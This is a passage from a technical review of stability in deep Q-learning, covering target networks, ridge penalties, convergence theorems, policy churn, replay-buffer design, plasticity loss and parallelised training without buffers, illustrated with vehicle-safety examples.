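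In practice, engineers often keep the step size constant, and then a target network can help. However, with a constant step size, random variation between batches keeps the weights moving within some distance of the solution. Smaller steps reduce this distance. Fellows and colleagues suggest using a constant step size until the estimates stop improving, then reducing it and repeating. Their theorem implies that an engineer who reduces the step size late in training may also need to lengthen the update period.

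### What regularisation can and cannot fix

Regularisation adds a term to the update that restrains the weights. Fellows and colleagues propose a term that depends on the difference between the online and target networks. The term is zero when the two networks agree, so it doesn't change the solution. They claim that, with suitable settings, it can always make complete refitting stable.

The two-state example contradicts this claim. The extra term changes H and J equally, so J − H stays at 0.8. A complete refit multiplies w by 1 + 0.8/H, which is above 1 for every positive H. If H is negative, gradient steps move away from the fit. Very strong regularisation brings the factor close to 1, but the proof relies on a limit below 1. The theorem about partial refitting still holds, but only where complete refitting is already stable.

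Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, use a ridge penalty, which pulls every weight towards zero at each update. With a penalty of strength ρ, each complete refit in the two-state example multiplies w by 1.8/(1 + ρ), so w converges to zero for any ρ above 0.8. Zero happens to be the correct value in this example.

In other problems the penalty changes the answer. Suppose a single state always leads back to itself with a reward of 1, and γ = 0.9. Its true value is 10, but the penalised estimate is 1/(0.1 + ρ), which is 9.1 for ρ = 0.01 and 1.1 for ρ = 0.8.

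The penalty distorts the values of rare states most, because it acts at every update, including those that contain no information about the state. When values are stored in a table, it shrinks each entry to h/(h + ρ) of its target, where h is the share of updates that involve the entry. With ρ = 0.01, an entry involved in half the updates keeps 98% of its target. An entry involved in one update in 1,000 keeps 9%, so a state worth −100 would be valued at about −9. For a safety-critical policy, a penalty that looks harmless on ordinary data could therefore lead to underestimating the value of avoiding an accident.

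Zhang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with linear approximation converges with probability 1 when it combines a ridge penalty with a target network. The main conditions are:

- The target network moves towards the online network at every update, and it becomes ever slower relative to the online network as training continues.
- Two limits prevent the weights from growing too large. Zhang and colleagues expect these to have no effect most of the time.
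- The features are small enough, and the bound on their size can be strict.
- The policy that collects the data changes smoothly with the estimates and keeps trying every action in every state.

The theorem can allow shrinking steps because, under the first condition, the target network slows down along with them. The last condition is realistic in one respect, because it allows for a data-collecting policy that may change during training, as it does in deep Q-learning. But the estimates converge to a penalised solution, and the theorem for Q-learning does not bound how far that solution is from the true values.

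Zhang and colleagues also ran their algorithm on Baird's counterexample, with constant step sizes and without the two limits. It converged even without the ridge penalty, while ordinary Q-learning diverged even with a mild one. They do not establish when the penalty can safely be zero.

Their other experiment uses a two-state problem, devised by Zico Kolter, in which linear approximation can represent the true values almost exactly. Without a penalty, the error of the TD solution still becomes arbitrarily large as one state's share of the data approaches about 71%. A penalty of 0.01 doesn't prevent this, but penalties of 0.02 and 0.03 do. An algorithm can therefore converge and still produce very poor estimates because of how often each state appears in its data.

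### From judging a policy to choosing one

The theorems of Fellows and colleagues and of Lee and He (2019) concern policy evaluation, where the learner estimates the value of a fixed policy. Lee and He's *Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning* proves convergence for a target network that moves gradually towards the online network. The proof assumes linear approximation and independent samples drawn at the frequencies that the evaluated policy produces. Ordinary TD learning already converges under these conditions, so the result shows that adding a target network preserves convergence but leaves open whether it can cure divergence. In the paper's simulations, target networks slowed learning at first but later gave smaller and less variable errors.

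Q-learning is harder to analyse because the maximum in its target uses the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimate. When the estimates change, the greedy policy can change, and so can the way errors spread. Alternating between two policies can cause divergence even if neither policy does so on its own. Suppose the errors in two weights are x and y. A refit under policy 1 turns (x, y) into (2y, 0), and a refit under policy 2 turns it into (0, 2x). Repeating either policy removes all error after two refits. Alternating them, starting with policy 2, turns (1, 0) into (0, 2) and then (4, 0), so the error quadruples every two refits.

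One way to handle the maximum is to require every update to shrink the largest error among all state-action pairs. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, derive a condition for this in the linear case, without a target network. For each pair, add up the effects that updates to all other pairs have on its estimate, weighted by how often they occur. This spillover must be small compared with the effect of the pair's own updates:

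(1 + γ) × spillover ≤ (1 − γ) × own effect

The condition requires a pair's own updates to affect it at least 19 times as much as all other pairs' updates together when γ = 0.9, and 199 times as much when γ = 0.99. If a pair makes up one record in 1,000, then even with γ = 0.9, an update to another pair can have, on average, at most about 1/19,000 of the effect on it that its own update has. Achiam and colleagues call the condition extremely restrictive, and a network that generalises at all will usually violate it. The violation doesn't prove that training will diverge, but it shows that rare pairs are the hardest to protect from changes made for common ones.

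They also describe a feedback loop for pairs missing from the data. Generalisation from other pairs may raise a missing pair's estimate, bootstrapping then raises the estimates that depend on it, and generalisation raises the missing pair's estimate again. They suspect that a target network helps by slowing the spread of bad updates, so that they can average out or new data can correct them. If so, a target network gives less protection when training on fixed medical records, because no new data arrive.

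The first convergence results for Q-learning with linear approximation relied on restricting how the data is collected. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2008) gives conditions for convergence when a fixed policy collects the data. Zhang and colleagues object that this kind of result requires the fixed policy to be close to the greedy policy, which is rarely the case because the greedy policy keeps changing.

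### A worst-case test for Q-learning

*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) allows the greedy policy to change. Each policy has its own matrix describing how a refit changes the errors, and training multiplies the errors by a sequence of these matrices. The joint spectral radius is the largest long-run growth factor per step that any such sequence can produce. In the example of the two alternating policies, it is 2, although repeatedly applying either matrix alone eliminates the error. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) uses the same measure to test ordinary Q-learning.

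Lee proves that if the joint spectral radius for complete refits is below 1, Q-learning converges for every sufficiently long update period, provided the step size is constant and not too large. It also converges if the target network moves a small enough fraction of the way toward the online network at each update. In both cases the weights converge to the exact solution of the linear problem, without a ridge penalty or limits on their size.

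However, ordinary updates can converge where complete refits diverge. Suppose a learner has one weight, w, and its target is −1.5w⁻, where w⁻ is the target network's copy of w. Without a target network and with a step size of 0.1, each update shrinks w by 25%. A complete refit multiplies w by −1.5, so the estimate changes sign and grows in magnitude. With the same step size, training converges if the target network is updated every 15 steps or fewer, and diverges if it is updated every 16 or more. A longer update period therefore may not fix unstable training.

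The test is also hard to apply because it needs one matrix for every policy that picks a single action in each state. With two actions and 20 states, that is 1,048,576 matrices. Computing them requires the environment's transition probabilities, which Q-learning is designed to work without. A joint spectral radius above 1 also does not prove divergence, because real training might never produce the worst sequence of matrices.

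Lee's main analysis replaces random samples with exact averages and assumes that every state-action pair keeps a fixed, positive share of the data. In a replay buffer, the shares change as the policy changes, and some pairs may have no records. Lee argues that standard methods can extend the analysis to include sampling noise. The convergence proof in *Learning the Target Network in Function Space* (2024) also covers only exact averages, although the algorithm learns from samples.

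Other proofs change the algorithm or restrict the approximation, and Lee describes two of them. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) combines a target network with truncation, which cuts off estimates outside a fixed range, and guarantees accuracy only to within an error that depends on the approximation. Truncated estimates can still be wrong. If the learner in the two-state example updates only A and truncates estimates at 10, w settles at 9 instead of zero. Che and colleagues showed in 2024 that target networks can stabilise learning from off-policy data when a linear approximation has more weights than it needs. This result brings the theory a little closer to large neural networks, but it mainly concerns estimating values and depends on further assumptions about the problem.

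None of these theorems guarantees that the 2015 deep Q-network converges. Lee's theorem most closely matches how that network copies weights, but it assumes fixed features, whereas a deep network's features change throughout training. Fellows and colleagues allow features to change but assume a fixed policy.

### Values that settle while the policy keeps changing

The greedy policy may keep changing even when the estimates converge. A 1998 paper reported that Q-learning can swing between the best and worst policies, and a small driving problem shows how this can happen.

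Suppose the vehicle first meets each obstacle at a distance. If it continues, it earns 1 and meets the same obstacle again at close range, where continuing earns −9 on average. Braking earns 0 and ends the encounter. The best policy continues once and then brakes, but the network gives continuing the same estimate at both distances. The vehicle explores with a random action 10% of the time, so it takes the action with the lower estimate 5% of the time. The discount factor is zero to keep the example simple, so each target is just the reward and a target network makes no difference.

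While the vehicle prefers braking, it continues only by accident and rarely does so twice in a row. For each record of continuing at close range there are 20 from a distance, so the average reward for continuing is (20 × 1 − 9)/21 = 0.52. This is better than braking, so the vehicle comes to prefer continuing. It then has nearly as many records from close range as from a distance, the average falls to about −3.9, and the vehicle goes back to braking.

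With shrinking step sizes, the estimated value of continuing converges to 0, which is exactly the value of braking. The policy never settles, because even a small movement of the estimate across zero reverses the vehicle's preference. In the long run, the vehicle prefers continuing in about one encounter in 260. An engineer watching the value estimates would see them converge, but if the policy were frozen at a randomly chosen encounter, there would be about a 0.4% chance that it would continue towards every obstacle, even at close range.

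The switching occurs because the vehicle estimates the value of continuing mostly from situations its current policy leads to, then applies the same estimate to other situations. A replay buffer can slow the switching by mixing records from both phases, but its contents still depend on the policy.

Reversing the signs gives a different failure. Suppose a vehicle is joining a busy road, and the reward is −1 for edging forward, 9 for completing the manoeuvre and 0 for waiting. If its policy favours waiting, its experience of going is mostly the penalty for edging forward, so it estimates the value of going at −0.52 and keeps waiting. If its policy favours going, it estimates that value at about 3.9 and keeps going. The values converge and the policy stays the same in both cases, but the first policy receives almost no reward, while the second receives about 8 per encounter when the vehicle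 completes the manoeuvre. The initial weights determine which policy a vehicle learns, so two training runs can converge equally well and still produce opposite behaviour.

### An exact solution that chooses the dangerous action

The convergence theorems describe how close the network's weights get to a solution, and that solution depends most on the situations most common in the data. In the driving example at the start, obstacles make up about one sixth of the states. Suppose the network has separate baseline values for a clear road and an obstacle, but adds the same bonus for continuing in either case. The data contain both actions equally often in each state.

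On a clear road, continuing is worth 1 more than braking. At an obstacle, given the network's other estimates, it is worth about 1.14 less. The best fit weights these differences by how common the states are:

(5/6) × 1 − (1/6) × 1.14 = 0.64

Repeated refitting converges to this bonus from any starting values that the rewards allow. Every run gives the same policy, and all the estimates stay below the limit of 10. Training fully meets the standards of the convergence theorems, but the vehicle still continues towards every obstacle. Letting the bonus differ between the two states would correct the policy, but changing the update period or step size would at best give the same solution.

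## 2020 to 2026: policies that differ between updates and between training runs

A deep Q-network can train without soft divergence and still produce a policy that is hard to predict. The policy depends only on which action has the highest estimate, so a small change in the estimates can change which action it chooses. The network uses the same weights for all states, so every update also changes the estimates for states outside the batch. The order of the estimates can therefore change even when stable training keeps them within a sensible range.

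Suppose a vehicle is on a clear road, and its network estimates the value of using the left lane at 8.02 and the right lane at 8.00. An update on 32 unrelated transitions lowers the left lane's estimate by 0.03 and raises the right lane's by 0.01. The estimates are now 7.99 and 8.01, so the vehicle chooses the right lane instead, although neither estimate changed by more than half a percent. The same changes would not alter its choice to brake at an obstacle, where the estimate for braking would fall from 7.63 to 7.60 and the estimate for continuing would rise from 6.45 to 6.46.

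### How often the preferred action changes

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often a single update changes a network's preferred action. They trained Double DQN on 15 Atari games, with three runs per game. They compared the online and target networks' preferred actions in states drawn from the replay buffer one update after each copy, when the target network was exactly one update behind.

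A single update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states on average, far more than specialists expected. In an informal survey, more than 50 practitioners, including three inventors of the deep Q-network, estimated how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states. Their median answer was 1,000. At 10% per update, ten million updates would change the preferred action in each state about a million times on average.

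The changes accumulate only up to a point. In R2D2, a larger agent whose network has a memory, policies 20 updates apart usually differed in a substantial share of states, and policies 100 updates apart differed in only slightly more. The share generally levelled off between 20% and 60%. This fits the idea that the policy's action keeps switching in some states while staying settled in others.

Churn also continued after scores had stopped improving, at about 5% of states per update. If the same rate applied to a vehicle that makes 3,600 decisions an hour, two successive versions of its network would choose different actions in about 180 of them, even if their average rewards were identical.

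### What target networks and replay do to churn

The two agents used replay and target networks very differently, yet had similar amounts of churn.

| | Double DQN | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Uniform | Prioritised |
| Average uses of each transition | 8 | 1 |
| Transitions per update | 32 | 2,560 |
| Updates between target-network copies | 7,500 | 400 |
| Length of returns | 1 step | 5 steps |
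| States that change action per update | About 9% | About 6% |

The agents also differ in their networks and optimisers, so the table cannot isolate the effect of any one setting. Schaul and colleagues ran a more direct test, starting from Double DQN agents that had trained for 50 million frames. Churn stayed high when they fixed the policy that supplied the data, and it stayed at a similar level when they also replaced the bootstrapped targets with the returns actually received, which never change. A target network only slows the movement of the targets, so it cannot remove churn that persists when the targets are fixed.

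"The Phenomenon of Policy Churn" (2022) reports that churn, the rapid change in which actions the network ranks highest, dropped sharply when only the last layer was trained, which left a linear function of fixed features. The paper's most likely explanation for churn is the combination of noisy updates and a deep network in which each update can affect every state.

Churn helps during training because a changing policy tries different actions. Double DQN often learned well without any random actions after the early phase. When it acted with the target network instead, so that its behaviour changed only once every 7,500 updates, scores fell in some games. When it also took no random actions, performance collapsed in most games. But copying the weights into a separate acting network about once every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit, so most of the churn is unnecessary for exploration.

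### When a change of action is dangerous

Many changes are harmless because the old and new actions are equally good. Schaul and colleagues checked this in Catch, a game where the player moves a paddle under a falling ball, which is small enough that they could calculate the correct values. Late in training, most churn occurred in states where several actions tied for best. The network changed its action less and less often in states where the choice affected the result.

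But a small difference in value can correspond to a large difference in safety. Suppose the right lane passes a hidden driveway, where the chance of a collision is 1 in 10,000, and the left lane is safe. A collision brings a penalty of 100 and forfeits future rewards worth about 8.5, so the true difference in value between the lanes is about 0.011. The update in the lane example changed the difference between the estimates by 0.04, which is enough to reverse their order. A vehicle that passed 100 such driveways a day in the right lane would collide about once every 100 days.

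Churn can also be dangerous if a vehicle keeps learning on the road. Steering left or right around an obstacle may be equally good, but a vehicle that starts to the left and then switches to the right may hit it.

Advantage Learning lowers the value estimates of every action except the one the network currently rates highest. This widened the gaps between actions and substantially reduced churn, but it could also make a mistaken preference harder to reverse.

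### Penalising changes outside the batch

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, studied how churn builds up. For a small step, the change in the estimate for a state s̄ and action ā outside the batch is approximately

η × [ ∇Q(s̄, ā) · ∇Q(s, a) ] × δ

where δ is the prediction error for the state and action in the batch. The product in brackets measures how far the two estimates depend on the same weights. If an update raises its own estimate by 0.2 and the overlap is 15% as strong as the update's effect on itself, the other estimate rises by 0.03. That estimate may then enter later targets or change which action the maximum selects, so the churn from one update influences the next.

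Their method, CHAIN, draws a second batch from the replay buffer and adds a penalty to the training error:

λ × average of [ Q(s̄, ā; w) − Q(s̄, ā; w_prev) ]²

Here w_prev is the weights vector from one update earlier. The penalty discourages changes to predictions outside the training batch, whereas a target network delays changes to the targets. In tests of Double DQN on simplified Atari games, the penalty reduced churn and raised scores, most clearly in Asterix and Seaquest.

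Tang and Berseth also tested actor-critic methods, which train a separate policy network alongside the value network. Penalising changes in the values helped these methods only slightly. They suggest that the target network had already limited the harm from these changes, since its delay keeps recent changes out of the targets. This is compatible with the earlier finding that fixed targets do not stop churn, because the online network's ranking of actions can still change.

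Another test used fixed data to train a simulated hand to turn a pen. Training with a penalty on policy changes gave an average score of 99.7 over 12 runs, with a standard error of 2.0. The ordinary algorithm scored 81.1, with a standard error of 13.5. This suggests that reducing policy changes can make training more reproducible. However, the ordinary algorithm's results came from a public benchmark, so the two standard errors may not be comparable.

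The penalty could also suppress useful generalisation. When a collision lowers the estimates for similar situations outside the batch, that change counts as churn too. Tang and Berseth list the effects of churn on generalisation and of experience replay on churn as open problems. None of these studies tested whether the penalty slows learning from rare accidents.

### Buffer size, age of data and updates per step

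Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, separated three properties of replay that engineers often change together. Capacity is the number of stored transitions. The age of the oldest data is the number of updates since the agent collected it. The replay ratio is the number of updates per step of experience, which equals age divided by capacity. In the 2015 deep Q-network, the ratio is 250,000/1,000,000 = 0.25.

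The average number of draws per transition is the replay ratio times the batch size, so it does not depend on the buffer's capacity. A buffer ten times as large would keep the record of an accident for 2.5 million updates, but the algorithm would still draw it only eight times on average. Drawing it more often requires a higher replay ratio, larger batches or prioritisation.

Fedus and colleagues varied capacity and age separately for a version of Rainbow on 14 Atari games, with three runs per game. The table shows the median change in score relative to the standard settings.

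| Age of oldest data | 100,000 transitions | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million updates | −75% | −77% | −55% |
| 2.5 million updates | −78% | −57% | +29% |
| 250,000 updates | −70% | Standard | +18% |
| 25,000 updates | −32% | +17% | Not run |

Larger buffers and fresher data generally helped. But every agent received the same number of updates, so an agent with a lower replay ratio also collected more experience. The agents that gained 17% and 18% collected ten times as much experience as the standard agent, while the agent that gained 29% kept the standard replay ratio of 0.25 and collected the same amount.

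Fresher data lowered scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are very rare. The drop occurred when the age of the oldest data fell from 2.5 million updates to 250,000, with a replay capacity of 10 million. Agents trained only on data from recent policies did not seem to find the rewards. Old data may also help agents learn from rare accidents, but the study measured only scores.

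The benefit of a larger buffer also depended on multi-step returns. Increasing the capacity from 1 million to 10 million transitions, with the replay ratio fixed, improved Rainbow by 28.7% but the original deep Q-network by only 0.1%. Adding three-step returns to the original network let it benefit from the larger buffer, but adding prioritised replay did not. Removing multi-step returns from Rainbow eliminated the benefit.

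Fedus and colleagues found some evidence that larger buffers help by reducing the effects of noise in multi-step returns. The benefit shrank when they made the games less random, but it did not disappear, so this is only part of the explanation. They found less support for the idea that multi-step returns offset the instability caused by older data by relying less on bootstrapping. When they kept one-step returns but multiplied the bootstrapped value by the smaller factor γⁿ, a larger buffer still did not help.

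### When early experience dominates

A high replay ratio makes more use of each transition, but it can make the network overfit its earliest data. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with soft actor-critic, an off-policy method, on a simulated four-legged robot. They collected 100 transitions, trained on them for 100,000 updates, and then resumed normal training. The agent still had not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

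That is 1,000 updates per transition, 4,000 times the replay ratio of the 2015 deep Q-network, which starts with 50,000 random steps. An agent with only nine updates per step also performed poorly. When the researchers gave its replay buffer to an agent with fresh weights, the new agent learned quickly, so the failed agent had collected adequate data but had lost the ability to learn from it.

Their remedy is to reset the last layers of the network periodically and keep the replay buffer. They tested this on SPR, a descendant of Rainbow, in 26 Atari games with 20 runs per game. Resets raised the interquartile mean score from 0.380 to 0.478, where 1 is the human score. The benefit grew with the replay ratio and exceeded 40% at four updates per step. It also grew with the length of the returns, from nothing at three steps to up to 40% at 20 steps.

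In one task, an agent must swing up a pole and receives a reward only for success. About 2% of the recorded attempts reached the goal, but the network learned nothing useful from them. With resets, it learned a nearly optimal policy. A network can therefore lose the ability to learn from rare events even when they are stored.

Resets cause brief collapses in performance, which would be unacceptable in a vehicle on the road. Nikishin and colleagues also found that emptying the replay buffer was very harmful, because the reset layers need the old data to relearn.

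### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Early overfitting may be one form of a broader problem called loss of plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) defines this as the point at which further training improves a network less effectively than it would improve a freshly initialised one. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found it in the deep Q-network and Rainbow when the environment kept changing. In both, only a tiny fraction of the network's units still produced nonzero outputs.

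These networks use units that output max(0, x). If x is −2, the output is zero, and a small change in the incoming weights leaves it at zero, so the gradient is zero and does not change those weights. Replacing each unit with a pair that outputs max(0, x) and max(0, −x) keeps at least one active unless x is zero. This reduced the loss of plasticity, but the agents still forgot what they had learned earlier.

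The target network may contribute to loss of plasticity, because each copy changes the values that the online network must fit. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) lists these periodic changes among the sources of changing data in reinforcement learning. However, plasticity can also be lost without them. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) reports severe loss of plasticity in image classifiers trained on thousands of successive tasks, without any bootstrapping. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) also found plasticity loss in on-policy agents. Several remedies from other settings failed in these agents, and some were worse than doing nothing.

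Researchers still disagree about what causes plasticity loss. *AltNet* describes the cause as unknown, while *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) claims to identify two causal mechanisms and proposes a remedy based on them. Tang, Berseth and others proposed in 2025 that reducing churn also reduces plasticity loss. Research continued in October 2026 with *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, which concerns environments with random outcomes.

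When engineers discover a new hazard for a vehicle, retraining its existing network on data about that hazard may bring little improvement. Training a new network on the same data would help show whether the old weights or the data limited the improvement.

### Differences between training runs

Runs that differ only in random seed can end very differently. In the churn experiments, one of three Double DQN runs on Freeway reached a high score and the other two collapsed to zero. The failed runs had much less churn, so a policy that rarely changes is not necessarily a good one.

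Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed separate measures for variation within a training run, between runs, and between repeated tests of a fixed policy. For each, they measured the typical spread with the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) and the worst results with conditional value at risk (the average of, for example, the worst 20% of results).

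Suppose five training runs score 20, 96, 97, 98 and 100. The median is 97 and the interquartile range is 2, so training looks highly reproducible. The average of the worst 20% of runs is 20, which shows that one run failed.

Chan and colleagues applied these measures to the deep Q-network, Rainbow and two other variants on 60 Atari games, with five runs per game for each algorithm, or 1,200 runs in total. Rainbow had a significantly higher median score than IQN, a variant that predicts the distribution of returns. But IQN ranked better than Rainbow on many of the reliability measures, in some cases significantly. Because scores are on different scales across games, the main results are average rankings, which show which algorithm was more consistent but not by how much.

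Five runs per game can also miss occasional training failures. If one run in ten fails, there is a 59% chance that all five succeed. The tests of fixed policies lasted 125,000 steps, or about 2.3 hours of play, which is too short to measure the rate of rare accidents.

Even in a longer test, rare collisions could have little effect on the average of the worst 5% of episodes. If a policy has one collision in a million episodes, the worst 5% consists of 50,000 episodes, and a penalty of 100 lowers their average by only 0.002.

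*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies these measures to agents that defend computer networks, and points out that a smaller spread between runs means fewer runs are needed to find a good agent. *Neetyabhas* (2026) tested two actor-critic methods related to Q-learning, TD3 and DDPG, on public policy simulations. Versions that accounted for uncertainty had more variable rewards during training than the ordinary versions, probably because the uncertainty made the rewards fluctuate. Methods designed to handle uncertainty may therefore need closer monitoring during training.

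### Which checkpoint to deploy

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. The last checkpoint is a poor default choice because performance can drop at any time. *Never Worse, Mostly Better* (2019) uses one of Chan and colleagues' measures, the drop from the best score so far, to detect agents that suddenly lose learned behaviour. Chan and colleagues note that when training is unstable, checkpoints must be saved and tested more often to catch the best performance.

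Choosing the checkpoint with the highest test score creates the same upward bias as taking the maximum of several action values. Suppose 40 checkpoints are equally good, and each score has a random error drawn uniformly from −500 to 500 points. By the earlier formula, the highest score will be too high by 39/41 × 500 ≈ 476 points on average.

Safety tests have the same problem. If every checkpoint fails in 1% of episodes, each has a 5% chance of completing 300 episodes without a failure. But if an engineer tests 40 checkpoints independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one will do so. The engineer should therefore use one set of tests to choose a checkpoint and a new set to estimate its failure rate.

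Lowering the learning rate towards zero before saving the final checkpoint makes the choice of checkpoint less arbitrary. In a preliminary experiment by Schaul and colleagues with an actor-critic agent, churn fell to zero as the learning rate did. Successive checkpoints then choose the same actions, although those actions may still be wrong.

### Retraining and freezing

Because of churn, even brief retraining can change many decisions. If one update changes 5% of actions, the preferred action changes in 50,000 of a million recorded situations. Engineers can find these situations with little effort by running the old and new networks on the same records, and can examine the dangerous ones first. The new policy still needs its own safety tests, because this comparison does not show what would happen after the new actions and does not cover situations absent from the records.

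Freezing the weights ends churn, but it also makes temporary errors permanent. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous situations, and late in training the network gives a wrong action the highest value in each of them 1% of the time. A checkpoint saved at a random moment will then contain ten such errors on average, though further training might have corrected each one within a few updates.

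## 2024 to 2026: deep Q-learning without target networks or large buffers

A replay buffer for Atari games takes up about 26 gigabytes of memory, and a target network trains the online network on values that may be thousands of updates old. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers trained Q-networks without one or both, and in some tests the simpler methods scored as well as the originals. Other techniques now provide much of the stability, but an agent without a buffer keeps no record of its past accidents.

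### PQN: many simulations instead of a buffer

Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, removed both devices at once. Their method, PQN (parallelised Q-network), trains a single network on many copies of a simulator that run side by side. It repeats four steps:

1. Run every copy for a short stretch, usually taking the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one.
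2. Work backwards through each stretch to compute the targets.
3. Split the transitions into small batches and train on them, in one or more passes.
4. Discard the transitions and start again with the updated network.

Running copies of the game in parallel replaces random sampling from a replay buffer, because transitions from separate games differ from one another much as random draws do. Unlike the data in a replay buffer, these transitions all come from the current policy. Learning is still off-policy, because the agent explores with random actions while the targets assume it takes the best action.

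The target for step t is

Rₜ = rₜ + γ [ λRₜ₊₁ + (1 − λ) max Q(sₜ₊₁, a′; w) ]

The weights w are those of the online network, since there is no delayed copy. With λ = 0 this is the ordinary one-step target, and larger values give more weight to the rewards that followed. Gallici and colleagues got the best Atari scores with λ = 0.65, far above those with λ = 0. At that setting, a target includes an average of about three steps of real rewards before it relies on an estimate. If γ is 0.99, these settings also mean that 11% of a collision penalty immediately reaches the target for the action five steps before, provided both steps fall in the same stretch.

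### How layer normalisation limits divergence

PQN's other stabiliser is layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a layer's outputs from each output and divides by their standard deviation, separately for each input. Outputs of 2, 4, 6 and 8 become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If training doubles all the incoming weights, the outputs become 4, 8, 12 and 16, but the normalised values stay the same. Gallici and colleagues analysed a version that also divides by the square root of the number of units, which keeps the length of the resulting feature vector at 1 or less.

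In the original two-state example, raising the estimate for A by 1 raised its target by 1.8, because B's feature was twice as large as A's. If both states have features of length 1, a change to the last layer that raises A's estimate by 1 can raise B's by at most 1. A's target then rises by at most γ, so its estimate can catch up.

This argument covers repeated updates on one transition. Updates on many transitions can still combine to increase an error. Consider an error in the last layer's weights in some direction, and let a and b measure how strongly the current and next states' features respond to it. An update changes the error at a rate proportional to

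γab − a²

Without normalisation, b and this rate are both unbounded. With normalisation, b is at most 1, and the rate has a maximum of γ²/4 at a = γ/2, which is about 0.20 for γ = 0.9. A penalty that pulls the last layer's weights towards zero faster than this maximum guarantees that the error shrinks, whichever states the data contain.

But a penalty that strong would badly distort the values. For the state that always leads back to itself with a reward of 1, it would reduce the estimate from 10 to about 3.3. Gallici and colleagues therefore recommend using the penalty only if normalisation is not enough, and at first only on the last layer. On Baird's counterexample, normalisation provided most of the stability and a small penalty provided the rest, but the penalty made little difference by itself. In all their other tests, normalisation was enough.

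Vincent, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the performance-gap between target-free and target-based reinforcement learning*, measured how much normalisation helps when an agent keeps its replay buffer but loses its target network. They trained deep Q-networks on 15 Atari games and compared average scores over all of training. Removing the target network lowered the score by 60% in ordinary networks, but by only 10% in networks with layer normalisation.

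### What the proof assumes

Gallici and colleagues prove that learning with layer normalisation and a weight penalty converges without a target network or a buffer, even with off-policy data. Unlike most of the theorems about target networks, theirs covers a non-linear network whose features change during training. The main conditions are:

- The normalised layer is wide enough. The instability from non-linearity shrinks with the square root of the width, so halving it takes four times as many units. The theorem guarantees that some finite width is enough but doesn't give the number.
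- The network's units are smooth functions, which excludes the common max(0, x) unit.
- The step sizes shrink as in Watkins and Dayan's theorem, and the weights stay within a bounded region.
- The learner evaluates a fixed policy, using data whose long-run mix of states is also fixed.

The last condition is the furthest from practice, because PQN's policy, and therefore its data, changes throughout training. Gallici and colleagues list convergence among PQN's advantages in a table comparing it with other methods. That claim is stronger than the theorem supports, since the formula they analyse has no maximum over actions. They also note that the solution may differ from the true values.

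### Scores, speed and memory

On ten representative Atari games, PQN scored higher than PPO, the most widely used on-policy method, and trained in 1 hour compared with PPO's 2.5. It also beat Double DQN, with and without prioritised replay, after the same number of frames. Both versions of Double DQN made one update every four steps, while PQN made one every 64.

Across all 57 games, PQN matched Rainbow's median score after 300 million frames, while Rainbow usually trains for 200 million. PQN took about an hour and a half per game and Rainbow takes about three days, so PQN was roughly 50 times as fast. Its speed advantage was smaller against methods that already ran many simulations in parallel or kept everything on a graphics processor.

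| Benchmark | Comparison method | Memory saved | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | Traditional pipeline with one game running at a time | 26 GB | 50× |
| Smax, a team combat game | Replay on a graphics processor | 10 GB, up to hundreds | 6× |
| Craftax, an open-ended survival game | Replay on a graphics processor | 31 GB | 6× |
| Hanabi, a cooperative card game | R2D2 with parallel simulations | 250 GB | 4× |

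When Gallici and colleagues gave PQN a buffer of a million transitions, it reached the same final average score but took about six times as long. They attribute the slowdown to random access to some 30 gigabytes of data.

PQN reached human-level scores in 40 of the 57 Atari games. It did worst mainly in games where finding a reward takes long exploration, which Gallici and colleagues attribute to its simple random exploration. The lack of a replay buffer may also contribute, since Fedus and colleagues had found that old data helped Rainbow in two such games.

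### Meeting more accidents but keeping none

Parallel simulation produces more rare events per hour, but not per step. If an accident happens once in a million steps, PQN's 75 million steps per game would include about 75 accidents in an hour and a half. The original deep Q-network's 50 million steps would include about 50 over several days.

While accidents continue at this rate, the lack of a buffer may matter less than expected. PQN makes one update every 64 steps, so it makes about 15,600 updates between accidents. If the 2015 buffer held only one accident, twice as many updates would pass, on average, between draws of it.

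Once the policy learns to avoid accidents, PQN discards the last accident after a few training passes, long before the 2015 replay buffer would overwrite it. Adding simulators would not help, because they all run the same policy and stop producing accidents at the same time. Without accidents to train on, the network could lose its low value estimates for dangerous actions, as the agents in Adventure Seeker did.

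An engineer could instead reserve some of the simulators for known dangers. If 10 of 1,000 simulated vehicles always start close to an obstacle, the network keeps receiving examples of how its current policy handles obstacles. Like prioritised replay, this distorts how often situations appear in the training data, and it covers only dangers that the engineer has foreseen. Gallici and colleagues did not test such a scheme.

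Layer normalisation limits value estimates in unfamiliar situations. In the paper's formula, the size of an estimate cannot exceed the norm of the last layer's weight vector, whatever the input. This prevents extreme estimates, but an estimate within the limit can still favour the wrong action. The limit also applies to negative values, so valuing a collision at −100 requires a norm of at least 100, which a weight penalty discourages.

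### CrossQ: a buffer without a target network

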